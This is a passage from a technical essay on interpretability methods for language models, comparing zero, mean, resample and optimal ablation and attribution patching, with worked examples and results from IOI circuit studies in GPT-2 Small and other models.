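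The average estimate for resample ablation is therefore exactly the estimate for mean-ablation. Averaging the signed linear estimates from a thousand references gives the same result as averaging the references first and computing a single estimate, which takes less computation.

The true effects can still differ. In the earlier example, the head's output $a$ is $+1$ on half of all inputs and $-1$ on the other half, and the metric is $a^2$. At an input where $a = 1$, the slope is 2.

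| Reference | Linear estimate | True effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Draw of +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw of −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Average over draws | −2 | 0 |

Both linear estimates are $-2$, while the true effects are $-1$ for the mean and 0 for resampling. In general the true effects differ by $\mathbb{E}_r[M(r)] - M(\mu)$, which depends on how the metric curves over the range of outputs the head produces. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the head's outputs, then to second order

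$$\mathbb{E}_r[M(r)] - M(\mu) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} H_{ij} \Sigma_{ij}$$

In the example, $H = 2$ and $\Sigma = 1$, which gives the correct difference of 1. A single gradient contains no information about $H$, so averaging over references cannot recover this term.

This bears on the forum exchange *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, which starts from the suspicion that the mean is only a way to approximate resampling with less compute. One respondent answers that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods just overwrite an activation, but that the mean has an advantage because a resampled output "biases the model toward some particular corrupt output". For linear estimates, that bias is the term $\nabla M(a) \cdot (r - \mu)$, which averages to zero. The choice between the two interventions therefore matters for exact ablation but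 not for a signed linear score. Li and Janson reach a related conclusion for the case where the model's output depends linearly on a component. The mean is then the constant replacement with the lowest squared error. They add that models are usually far from linear, in which case the mean can be an arbitrarily poor replacement.

The equality holds only if the gradient comes from the current run and the scores keep their signs. The proof fails when Nanda's version patches the current prompt's outputs into runs on randomly drawn prompts, because each draw then uses a new gradient. Signs matter because estimates can cancel when averaged. For example, if a head's current output equals its mean of 0, the slope is 2 and the draws are $+1$ and $-1$, the estimates are $+2$ and $-2$. Their average is 0, which matches the mean reference, but their average absolute value is 2. For the same gradient,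 a score that takes the absolute value for each random pair before averaging can be larger than the score for the mean, but never smaller.

### Four heads, four references

A small example shows how much the choice of reference can matter. It has four new heads in one layer, and the metric is the first entry of their summed output plus twice the second, so the gradient is $(1, 2)$ everywhere. The "task mean" is a head's average output over prompts from the task under study, and the "general mean" is its average output over ordinary text.

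| Head | Clean output | Corrupted output | Task mean | General mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | unspecified |
| C | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| D | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | unspecified |

For head D and the corrupted reference, the distance is $(-2, -1) - (2, -1) = (-4, 0)$, and the estimate is $-4 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = -4$. The other estimates follow in the same way:

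| Head | Zero | Task mean | General mean | Corrupted output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | −2 | – | −4 |
| C | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −2 | – | −4 |

With zero as the reference, head A has the largest score in absolute size and D scores zero. With the corrupted output as the reference, B and D tie for the largest and A and C score zero. A researcher who kept the top head from the zero column would keep one that ties for last in the corrupted column.

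Because the metric is linear, every number in the table is also the true effect of that replacement, so curvature does not cause the disagreement. The researchers would still disagree after running every ablation exactly, because their ablations would use different reference activations.

The zero column adds up to $-7$ because the four heads together contribute exactly 7 to the metric on the clean prompt, so a zero reference divides the metric itself among the heads. The corrupted column adds up to $-8$, which is the change in the metric from the clean prompt (7) to the corrupted one ($-1$), and a corrupted reference divides up that change. In a real model these totals are only approximate, and the estimates add up only within a layer. Nanda warns that adding them across layers fails because a later head's output already depends on the earlier head's.

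Head A is a constant writer, meaning that its output doesn't depend on the text. It could be a head with a large value bias, or one that always attends to the first token. Only the zero reference gives it a nonzero score, and that score is all reference gap. Deleting A isn't safe, because the metric would fall by 3, but a fixed vector could replace it without changing the metric.

Head C writes $(2, 0)$ on every prompt of the task and averages to zero elsewhere, as a head that detects the sentence type might. It has zero importance when measured from the task mean, but from the general mean it is as important as B is from the task mean. Every IOI prompt also repeats a name, which is why Wang and colleagues took their mean over sentences with three unrelated names.

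They also restricted the average to sentences from the same template, because sentences from different templates have different parts of speech at the same position. This keeps grammatical information in the mean, so it doesn't count toward any head's effect. Each such restriction treats more of a head's output as constant. At the extreme, a reference set containing only the current prompt gives every head a score of zero.

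Heads B and D encode the difference between the two prompts. D has a constant part, $(0, -1)$, that lowers the metric by 2, and a varying part, $(2, 0)$ on the clean prompt, that raises it by 2. Measured against a zero reference, these effects cancel and D appears unimportant, even though its contribution to the metric changes by 4 when the prompt changes. B has no constant part, so its reference gap is zero and the zero and task-mean estimates agree.

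The corrupted estimates for B and D are exactly twice the task-mean estimates because the task mean here lies halfway between the clean and corrupted outputs. Whenever the mean is the midpoint of the pair, the two references must rank heads identically on that prompt. A mean over many sentences with many different names need not be the midpoint of any particular pair, and when it isn't, the rankings can differ.

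### What a matched pair hides

Nanda argues that a matched pair is meant to assign no importance to heads like A and C. On this view, a model is a huge collection of circuits, groups of components that each compute something, and any prompt activates many of them at once. On an IOI sentence, some circuits detect that the text is English, that the next word should be a name, or that the sentence describes someone giving something to someone. Others encode that "John" is two or three times as common as "Mary". All of these help produce the answer, so a researcher who wants to know how the model tells the two people apart has to remove their contributions.

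A pair of prompts that differ only in the repeated name does this without any need to understand the other circuits first. A circuit that behaves the same on both prompts produces the same outputs, so $a' - a$ is zero and so is the estimate. Nanda says the example reveals nothing about how the model recognizes an IOI sentence, and adds, "This is by design!" In Heimersheim and Nanda's factual recall example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with who the person is, but not those that only register that the answer is a country or that the sentence is about a political leader.

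The metric can also hide heads, even when the reference changes. Suppose a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 4 each and does nothing else. Its output may be far from zero, but deleting it doesn't change the logit difference, so the gradient is orthogonal to the output and the estimate with a zero reference is also 0. Detecting this head requires changing both the reference and the metric, for instance to the probability of "Mary" alone. With the logit difference, a zero reference mainly adds heads whose constant output affects which of the two names gets the higher logit, perhaps through later heads.

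Nanda describes attention attribution, a score that needs no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight, which estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. The score is closely related to the mask gradient. A head's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so these products sum over all pairs of positions to exactly $a \cdot \nabla M(a)$. Nanda likes the method because it works on any text, but notes that without a corrupted prompt it no longer controls for anything. On IOI, it seemed to pick up connections that may serve to detect that a name should come next, or that the sentence is an IOI sentence.

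Neither behaviour is a defect in itself, but a matched pair misleads readers who take a score of zero to mean that the head does not matter for the task. The head may do essential work that both prompts need. Nanda addresses this by using several kinds of pairs, each isolating a different circuit.

### Changing the corruption

IOI is a good place to see this, because one can change so many details of the sentence separately. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of a sentence with the names John and Mary in the first clause and John in the second, and Nanda's post adds the one in the third row here:

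| Corrupted names | What changes | Can outputs in the first clause differ? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John and Mary … Mary | who the right answer is, and where that name stands | no |
| Mary and John … Mary | who the right answer is, but not where | yes |
| Mary and John … John | where the right answer stands, but not who | yes |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | the names, with the same pattern | yes |
| John and Mary … Alice | whether any name repeats | no |
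| Alice and Bob … Charlie | the names, and whether any repeats | yes |

The last column follows because heads never attend to later positions, so everything before the first changed word is identical in the two runs. If only the name in the second clause changes, every head's output in the first clause has a distance of exactly zero.

That is enough to hide part of the known IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which copy information about the subject onto the word after it. Induction heads such as 5.5 then use this information when the name appears again. The previous token heads act in the first clause. With the pair in the first row of the table, they get no credit for this, and when Nanda used a version of attribution patching to look for the inputs of head 5.5, the method found none. Swapping the two names in the first clause would change what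 the previous token heads write, so they could get credit.

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the choice of reference activations affects the S-inhibition heads. They used exact patching, replacing the outputs of all four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) with their outputs on sentences corrupted in different ways. The logit difference was 3.55 before patching.

| Corruption | Logit difference after patching | Change |
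| --- | --- | --- |
| New random names in the same pattern | 2.45 | −1.10 |
| First two names swapped | −0.99 | −4.54 |
| Second-clause name replaced by the other name | −3.16 | −6.71 |

The same four heads have an effect six times as large in the last row as in the first. Wang and colleagues explain this with two signals in the heads' output, one for the name to avoid and a stronger one for the position to avoid. Using new names disturbs only the name signal, while replacing the name in the second clause reverses both.

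The contrast is even sharper for the induction and duplicate token heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with altered positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop for the S-inhibition heads. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, it was less than 8%. A researcher who only tried new names might well conclude that these heads play no part in the task.

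The swapped-name corruption also shows that a pair can be informative even when both prompts have the same right answer. "Mary" is correct whether the sentence starts with "John and Mary" or "Mary and John", as long as John is the giver. *CircuitKIT* warns that an answer-preserving pair "carries no discriminating signal" for attribution patching, and its software checks for such pairs. The warning is sound for the paraphrases and added distractions it is meant to cover. It is also trivially true if the metric is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer, since the two are then the same token. But with the metric fixed as "Mary" minus "John", patching the four S-inhibition heads from the swapped sentence makes the model prefer "John". In the swapped sentence, the position to avoid changes along with the positions of the names, so the answer stays the same. Patching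 only the four heads changes the position to avoid but leaves the names where they were.

IOI researchers use the name "ABC" for two different corruptions. Wang and colleagues replace all the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) credits its "canonical ABC variant" to them but replaces only the name in the second clause. Kramár and colleagues also use a pair of this kind, with "Ashley" in place of the second "Michael". Both versions remove the repetition, but only the version with three new names changes the first clause. Previous token heads can therefore score under that version, while their first-clause outputs always score zero when only the second-clause name changes.

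The same approach works outside IOI. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studies how Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, learns a task from examples in the prompt, such as capitalizing a word. Corrupting the relation between inputs and outputs, while keeping every output capitalized, led to wrong answers that were still capitalized words. Corrupting the kind of output led the model to produce other tokens. The two corruptions therefore affect different information about what to do with the input and what an answer should look like, so heads that carry one kind may not stand out when researchers corrupt the other.

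It is less clear how often this changes the overall findings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that each choice of corruption can yield a different circuit from the same model and task. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for ESM-3, a protein sequence model, on the task of spotting repeated segments. Circuits found with different corruptions shared a core set of components, and some corruptions added others. The smallest circuits came from a corruption that uses BLOSUM, a standard table of how readily amino acids replace one another in related proteins. So the choice of corruption affected the ranking enough to change the circuit's size, but not its central mechanism. However, all of these corruptions targeted the same repeated segments, so one would expect them to agree more than the IOI corruptions, which target different properties of a sentence.

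Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of references in their benchmark, *MIB*. They scored the connections between components with the same first-order method and three references: the activation on a corrupted prompt, the mean, and a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. For each reference, they built circuits of many sizes from the top-scoring connections and measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, where 0 is best. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the corrupted reference scored 0.03, the mean 0.29 and the trained constant 0.30, against 0.75 for random scores. The corrupted reference also did better than the mean on every other combination of task and model they tested.

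This evaluation clearly favours the corrupted reference, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with its activations on the corrupted prompt, and the score estimates the effect of exactly that replacement. Mueller and colleagues say they expected the result for this reason. They also ran one test that doesn't depend on a replacement, using a model they had trained to solve IOI with a circuit known in advance. This let them measure directly how well the scores separated the circuit's connections from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The mean scored 0.78, the trained constant 0.77 and the corrupted reference 0.73. A result from one small artificial model isn't enough to establish that the mean is better, but it suggests that much of the corrupted reference's lead elsewhere comes from using the same reference to find the circuit and to judge it.

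## What counts as removing a head

Suppose we can rerun the model as often as we like and don't need gradients. We would still have to choose the right reference for the intervention, which is what we add to the residual stream in place of a head's output.

### The case for each replacement

Zero-ablation is the easiest to interpret because it is equivalent to deleting the head from the weights. The usual objection is that it gives later layers a residual stream that never occurred in training. Those layers were trained with the head's normal output present, including any constant part.

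Li and Janson describe a case where this objection fails. Dropout zeroes random parts of a network during training. If it zeroes whole components, the later layers learn to treat a zero as carrying no information, and zero-ablation becomes a fair test. But dropout also encourages redundant copies of the same computation, which makes the computation harder to locate. Retraining an existing model with dropout would also produce a different model from the one the researcher set out to understand.

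Mean-ablation can work better than zero-ablation even for pruning, where zero-ablation seems the natural choice. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) pruned GPT-2 Small for single tasks by working from the last layer to the first and removing every component whose ablation barely changed the model's predictions. One task was to supply the third letter of an acronym, such as the O in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With zero-ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters (excluding the embeddings) before accuracy collapsed. With mean-ablation, a model that kept all its MLPs but only 2 of its 144 heads still got every test prompt right. A fixed vector replaced the 196,608 weights of each of the other 142 heads.

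That result shows that the task did not require the 142 heads to respond to the particular prompt. The heads may still have contributed, because a mean over acronym prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common.

A single average used at every position can be added to the layer's output bias, as Asiaee's fixed vector can. A separate average for each position requires a small table of vectors, which has no entries for the later positions in a text longer than the reference inputs. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested only tasks with fixed-length prompts.

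On open-ended text, it is hard to say what the average should cover. *Thinking Sparks!*, which studies heads that become active when further training teaches a model to reason at length, gives this as a reason for using zero-ablation. Mathematics problems differ in length and meaning, and a given position may fall at any stage of the reasoning. In a pilot on AMC, a set of competition problems, the researchers mean-ablated five "reasoning heads" in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and then five heads from the original model's circuit. Each change lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The researchers took this to mean that mean-ablation separated the two groups too weakly, so they used zero-ablation as a deliberately aggressive test.

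The reference set does pose a problem, but an ablation's failure to separate the groups clearly is a poor argument against it unless the groups are known to differ. In the main zero-ablation experiment, which removed five to ten heads at a time, the same model's AMC score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. On this benchmark, zeroing made the reasoning heads look less important than the comparison group. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions brought the score to 0 on all four benchmarks, which suggests it broke something more general than reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on AIME 2024, a harder competition, from 40.0 to 53.3. The researchers sensibly treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

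Mean-ablation may also insert a vector the head never writes, since the average need not match any of its actual outputs. Resample ablation avoids this by inserting a vector the head produced on some input, but the later layers still receive that vector alongside outputs from other components that do not normally accompany it. Li and Janson point out that the components of a network nearly determine one another, so almost any change to one of them creates a combination that the model never produces by itself. The mismatch can be severe on IOI, where the prompts follow several templates and a random draw may replace the head's output on a name with its output on a verb. Resampling did less damage on Greater-Than, a year-completion task whose prompts all follow one template.

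False information from a resampled head may hurt the model's performance much more than the head's absence would. A defender of resampling could still cite the clash as evidence that the model was using the head, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much performance would drop without that head.

A matched input keeps the clash small by changing only one detail of the prompt, but many behaviours don't allow such a pair of prompts. To study the word "not", one might compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later word by one position, so patching replaces the head's output at "city" with its output at "a". Li and Janson give similar examples with reordered directions and misspelled words. Most researchers have avoided the problem by studying tasks that do allow good pairs, but this confines them to rather artificial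 text. A matched input is also designed to leave much of the head's information in place, so it is hard to call the result a model without the head.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson try to settle the choice of replacement with an argument. They distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed anything in training.

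In a simple example, a model sees two equally common inputs with opposite right answers and relies on a single head to tell them apart. The head's output $a$ is 6 on the first input and 4 on the second. The logit difference in favour of the first answer is $(a - 5)\ln 9$, so the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 when $a$ is 6, 0.5 when it is 5 and 0.1 when it is 4. The loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

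| Replacement for the head's output | Probability of the right answer | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mean, 5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Output on a randomly drawn input | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Output on the other input | 0.1 | 1.76 |
| Zero | almost 0 on the first input, almost 1 on the second | 5.17 |

With the mean in place, the model has lost the information and hedges between the answers. Its loss of 0.37 is the price of deletion. A random draw also tells the model nothing reliable about the input, but half the time it points confidently to the wrong answer, and the loss more than doubles. Zero lies far outside the range from 4 to 6, and the model responds as if it had overwhelming evidence for the second answer. (The example in the paper is starker. There the intact model is certain of its answers, so hedging costs $\ln 2$ and a wrong insertion costs infinitely much.)

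Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have performed on the task without the component, and then define the terms of that question one at a time.

They measure performance by how close the altered model's predictions stay to the original model's, because the aim is to explain that model, including its mistakes. By this measure, heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 Small, which make the correct name less likely, count as important if removing them changes the predictions. A score based on the right answers could treat their removal as an improvement. Comparing whole predictions also takes fewer examples, because a text has only one next token at each point, while the original model gives a probability for every possible next token.

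Next, they allow only the component's own value to change, since retraining the rest would produce a different model. They also require the new value to be independent of the input, and call any ablation that meets this condition total. Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and resample ablation are total. Using the output on the other input is only partial ablation. In the example, anyone who saw a 4 inserted would know that the head had written a 6. Adding random noise to the output is also partial, because the noisy value still contains some information about the original.

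The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Suppose two total ablations of the same head give different losses. Both remove all the information the head's output carries about the input, so the extra loss under the worse one must come from what it inserts. The head's importance should therefore be the smallest loss possible under any total ablation.

### Why no total ablation scores lower

Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with the constant that gives the smallest average loss. Write $g(a)$ for the average loss over the task's inputs when the constant $a$ replaces the head's output, and $a^*$ for the constant that minimizes it. Now take any total ablation and call its replacement $A$, which may be random. Because $A$ is independent of the input, the average loss over the cases where $A$ happens to equal $a$ is just $g(a)$. The overall loss is therefore an average of values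 of $g$, and an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \geq g(a^*)$$

Zero-ablation and mean-ablation each use a single value of $g$. Resample ablation averages $g$ over the outputs the head produces. None of them can score below optimal ablation.

The proof assumes that the replacement is independent of the input. Otherwise, the cases where the replacement equals $a$ are no longer a fair sample of the task, and their average loss need not be $g(a)$. A partial ablation can therefore give a lower loss. For example, adding a tiny amount of noise barely raises the loss.

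The theorem ranks ablations by average loss, so it does not cover procedures that average the model's predictions before computing the loss. In the example, if we averaged the predictions over many random draws, half would give the right answer a probability of 0.9 and half would give it 0.1. The averaged prediction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.37, the same as for the best constant. If no constant made this model give the right answer a probability near 0.5, averaging predictions could even do better than every constant.

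In the example, the mean is optimal because the two inputs are equally common. If the first input made up three quarters of the data, the mean would be 5.5, with a loss of 0.292, and the best constant would be about 5.39, with a loss of 0.286. A real model responds to a head in far more complicated ways, and no formula gives $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent on the loss. This finds a good constant but not necessarily the best one, so their measured losses may be slightly too high.

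### Is "best performance" the right question?

Optimal ablation gives a score of zero to any head that always writes the same vector, since the best constant to replace its output with is that vector. A head that writes one vector on every prompt of the task also scores zero, even if it writes something else on other prompts. Under optimal ablation, "without the component" therefore means without the component's information about which input the model received. Zero-ablation is the appropriate measure for someone who plans to delete a head and leave nothing in its place.

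This also affects the claim that extra loss is always spoofing. Suppose zeroing a constant writer lowers the metric by 3. The head's output carried no information about the input, so by the definitions above the whole effect is spoofing. The effect could equally be described as the loss of a contribution the model depends on. No measurement distinguishes these descriptions, which differ on whether a constant belongs to the head or to the background. For value biases, folding gives a good reason to put the constant in the background. The reason is weaker for a vector that a head writes only on one kind of text, since writing it on that text may be the head's function.

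Finding the best vector also requires a search. For each head, the optimizer can adjust 64 numbers at almost every position, and it need not choose a vector that means "no information". It could find one that makes the later layers perform well for an unrelated reason. The choice of loss limits this, because predictions can at most match those of the original model. Li and Janson also guard against it by searching only among vectors that the head's output matrix can produce. In experiments that cut individual connections between components, they use one constant per component, partly because a separate constant for each connection might give the model extra computing capacity.

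A more serious limit concerns heads that share their information. Suppose two heads both report which name appears twice, and the later layers can manage with either report. Replace one output with an uninformative constant, and the model relies on the other head, so the loss is close to zero for each of them. Insert a false report instead, and the two heads contradict each other, which may well change the prediction. The low score is correct as an answer to how well the model could do without that head. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model doesn't use it. (Later heads can also make up for a loss, which lowers the score in a similar way.)

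For the same reason, a researcher may want spoofing. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences so that false information about the repeated name would reach the later heads. The effect showed what information the S-inhibition heads were passing to the later ones. A measure designed to remove such effects would have been less useful.

So the argument for optimal ablation succeeds if the goal is to measure how much a model's performance on a given task depends on a head's information about the input. It doesn't show that optimal ablation is the right test for every purpose.

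### All 156 components on one task

Li and Janson compared six ablations on IOI in GPT-2 Small, applying each to the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks one at a time. They made matched prompts by replacing the names in a sentence with other random names. The "counterfactual mean" is a component's average output over these prompts. Under zero and optimal ablation, they left the first position unchanged because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and so carries no information about the input. This makes their zero ablation a little milder than deleting the head.

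| Ablation | Rank correlation with matched patching | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Matched patching | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

Zero ablation is the outlier in the first column. Mean and resample ablation rank the components about equally well by this measure, and taking the mean over prompts with other names makes hardly any difference. Most of the disagreement in ranking is between zero ablation and the other methods, as one would expect if many components have a large constant part.

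The correlations measure similarity to matched patching, not accuracy. Li and Janson compare against matched patching because they think it came closest among the earlier methods to isolating deletion. But it is a partial ablation and depends on how the researcher changes the names, so a correlation of 0.907 shows only that two reasonable methods largely agree.

The second column supports the spoofing argument more directly. Zero-ablation's extra loss could come from missing constants, but mean-ablation keeps each component's average output and its loss is still about three times the optimal loss at the median. Something in the mean itself must therefore be disturbing the later layers. Resampling does worse than the mean, perhaps because the IOI templates are not aligned.

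Matched patching looks close to optimal ablation at the median, but for the averages in the last column, the optimal loss is only about 12% of the matched loss. Both figures can hold only if matched patching causes much larger losses at a minority of components with strong effects. A likely reason is that some of these heads carry the names. Patching in a different name can make the model predict that name, while a good constant only makes its prediction less certain.

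The same pattern appeared when Li and Janson ablated nearly all of the model's connections at once to find small circuits that reproduce its IOI behaviour. With 1,000 of the 32,491 connections intact, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with matched patching, 62% lower than with the mean and 88% lower than with resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also compared much better with other circuits under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower, whereas under the other ablations, circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower.

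This improvement may mean that the hand-made circuit was nearly right and that spoofing had obscured this. But optimal ablation also trains its constants for each circuit under test, over 10,000 batches of prompts, so part of the improvement may come from that fitting.

### Strong heads that survive the choice

In other comparisons, the replacement appears to matter much less. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They ablated one such head in Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, and found where this made the model's predictions worse in 128 ordinary passages. They then calculated how much of the total harm was to predictions that required a successor.

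They did this with mean and resample ablation, and for three kinds of effect. The total effect includes the responses of all later layers to the replacement. The direct effect comes from changing only the head's contribution to the final residual stream, and the indirect effect comes from changing only what the later layers receive.

| Effect of the head | Share for successors, mean | Share for successors, resample |
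| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |

Switching between mean and resample ablation changes the share by at most about five points, while switching the kind of effect changes it by around thirty. Gould and colleagues reasonably conclude that the choice of ablation had little influence on their account of the head. But their comparison leaves out zero ablation, which is the outlier in the IOI data. Shares also don't reflect differences in overall size, so every share would have stayed the same if resampling had doubled the harm everywhere.

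A comparison that does include zero comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They searched for heads that a model needs for one ability and not for others. They zeroed random subsets of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and fitted a regression that attributes the drops to a few individual heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, they then ablated the five heads with the largest estimated effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using both methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with standard deviations over random seeds:

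| Ablation | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The difference between the two ablations is smaller than the variation between seeds. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, so the chosen heads clearly matter under either method.

We should expect agreement for these heads. Two of them, 16.21 and 15.13, account for most of the drop. Earlier work on arithmetic in the same model found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and 15.13 to the second. Their output has to change with the numbers, so an average can't replace it.

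The test left out the heads most likely to show a difference between zeroing and mean-ablation. Bair and colleagues excluded what they call universal heads, which damage many abilities at once when zeroed. One of them, 0.31, attends overwhelmingly to the token that begins every text. Zeroing it lowered scores by 47 points on programming tasks and 13 on general benchmarks. If it writes nearly the same vector each time, mean-ablation should do far less damage, and testing it would reveal more about how the choice of replacement affects results than testing the five mathematics heads.

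The selection is also one-sided, because the researchers found their heads with zero-ablation and only then checked them with mean-ablation. This shows that heads that look important under zero-ablation can stay important under mean-ablation, but it cannot reveal heads whose constant and varying parts cancel, since zero-ablation misses them.

### Why rankings and spot checks disagree

These results are compatible because they measure different things. A rank correlation weights every component equally, and most components have very small effects. If two ablations rank the same ten of 156 components highest, in the same order, but order the other 146 randomly and independently, the expected rank correlation is only about 0.18. If they instead agree on everything except the order of the top ten, which is exactly reversed, the correlation is 0.9995.

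The 0.590 for zero ablation could therefore come mainly from components that nobody would choose to study, or it could include serious disagreements among the top-ranked components. Li and Janson also report correlations between the logarithms of the losses, 0.626 for zero ablation and 0.908 for optimal ablation. These correlations depend on the sizes of the effects as well as their order, but taking logarithms gives a tenfold difference between two negligible losses as much weight as one between two large losses.

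A spot check has the opposite weakness, because it covers only heads that one method has already picked out. These heads often have effects large enough to remain visible after a moderate change in the replacement. To test whether the choice of replacement matters for the heads people care about, a researcher could rank all heads under each ablation, compare the top ten or twenty from each list, and run both ablations on every head that appears in only one of these top groups.

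## Where the gradient is taken

The estimate multiplies the metric's slope by the distance from the head's output to its replacement. Choosing a replacement fixes the distance, but the slope can change between those two points, so the estimate also depends on the linearization point, the activations at which the researcher computes the gradient.

### Three slopes for one replacement

Write $\delta = r - a$ for the displacement, and let the head's output move in a straight line from $a$ to $r$. With $t$ running from 0 to 1, the metric along this line is

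$$g(t) = M(a + t\delta)$$

The true effect is $g(1) - g(0)$. The slope at any point is $g'(t) = \nabla M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta$. Since $t$ runs from 0 to 1, each slope is a linear estimate of the whole effect. Every estimate so far has used the slope at $t = 0$.

In the toy example, where $M(a) = a^2$ and 0 replaces an output of 3, the slope of the metric is 6 at the start, 3 halfway and 0 at the end. Multiplying each slope by the change in output, $-3$, gives estimates of $-18$, $-9$ and 0. The true change in the metric is $-9$. All three estimates use the same replacement, so they have no reference gap and differ only in their curvature error.

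Taylor's theorem gives the error of the estimate at the start:

$$M(r) - M(a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at $a$, which describes how each slope changes with each entry of the output. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ is the second-order error, and $\Phi$ is the remainder. Zhang and Wang bound the remainder by $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the line. In the toy example $H = 2$ and $\delta = -3$, so the second-order term is 9, exactly the gap between $-18$ and $-9$.

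Doubling the displacement in the same direction doubles the estimate but quadruples the second-order term. The error therefore doubles relative to the estimate, so long displacements usually make the estimate less accurate. However, there is no error if the metric is linear along the displacement, and over a long displacement the higher-order terms can cancel the second-order term.

The choice of reference activation affects how far the head's output is moved. If a head's outputs have mean $\mu$ and total variance $V$ (the sum of the variances of the entries), their average squared distance is $V$ to the mean, $V + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$ to zero and $2V$ to an independently drawn output. When $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is much larger than $V$, the outputs are typically much further from zero than from their mean, so the zero-ablation estimate can have a larger curvature error as well as a reference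 gap.

At the end of the path, the second-order error has the opposite sign, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, with the Hessian now computed at $r$. At the midpoint, the second-order errors from the two halves cancel, leaving a third-order error. The midpoint therefore seems the best place to take a single gradient, but it requires more compute than the exact test, because each head needs its own run with its output moved halfway, followed by its own backward pass. At the start of the path, the model is running as usual, so one backward pass gives the slopes for every head.

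### A head that supplies the whole answer

The choice of point matters most when the model is confident. Suppose a model chooses between two names and one head supplies the entire logit difference of 4. Multiply the head's output by a mask variable $\xi$, so that the logit difference is $4\xi$. The probability of the right name is $\sigma(4\xi)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, and the loss is

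$$\mathcal{L}(\xi) = -\log \sigma(4\xi) = \log(1 + e^{-4\xi})$$

With the head intact the loss is 0.018. With the head zeroed the model is guessing, and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. The true effect of zero-ablation is therefore a rise of 0.675. The slope of the loss is $-4\sigma(-4\xi)$, and moving the mask from 1 to 0 reverses its sign, so each linear estimate is $4\sigma(-4\xi)$:

| Mask value at the linearization point | Probability of the right name there | Estimated rise in loss |
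| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.477 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Exact zero-ablation | | 0.675 |

The usual mask-gradient score, taken at one, is about a ninth of the true effect. The slope at zero is almost three times too large. Adding the second-order term at one raises the estimate by 0.141 to 0.213, which is still too low. The curvature grows along the path from one to zero, so its value at one poorly predicts the rest.

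### Adding up the slopes

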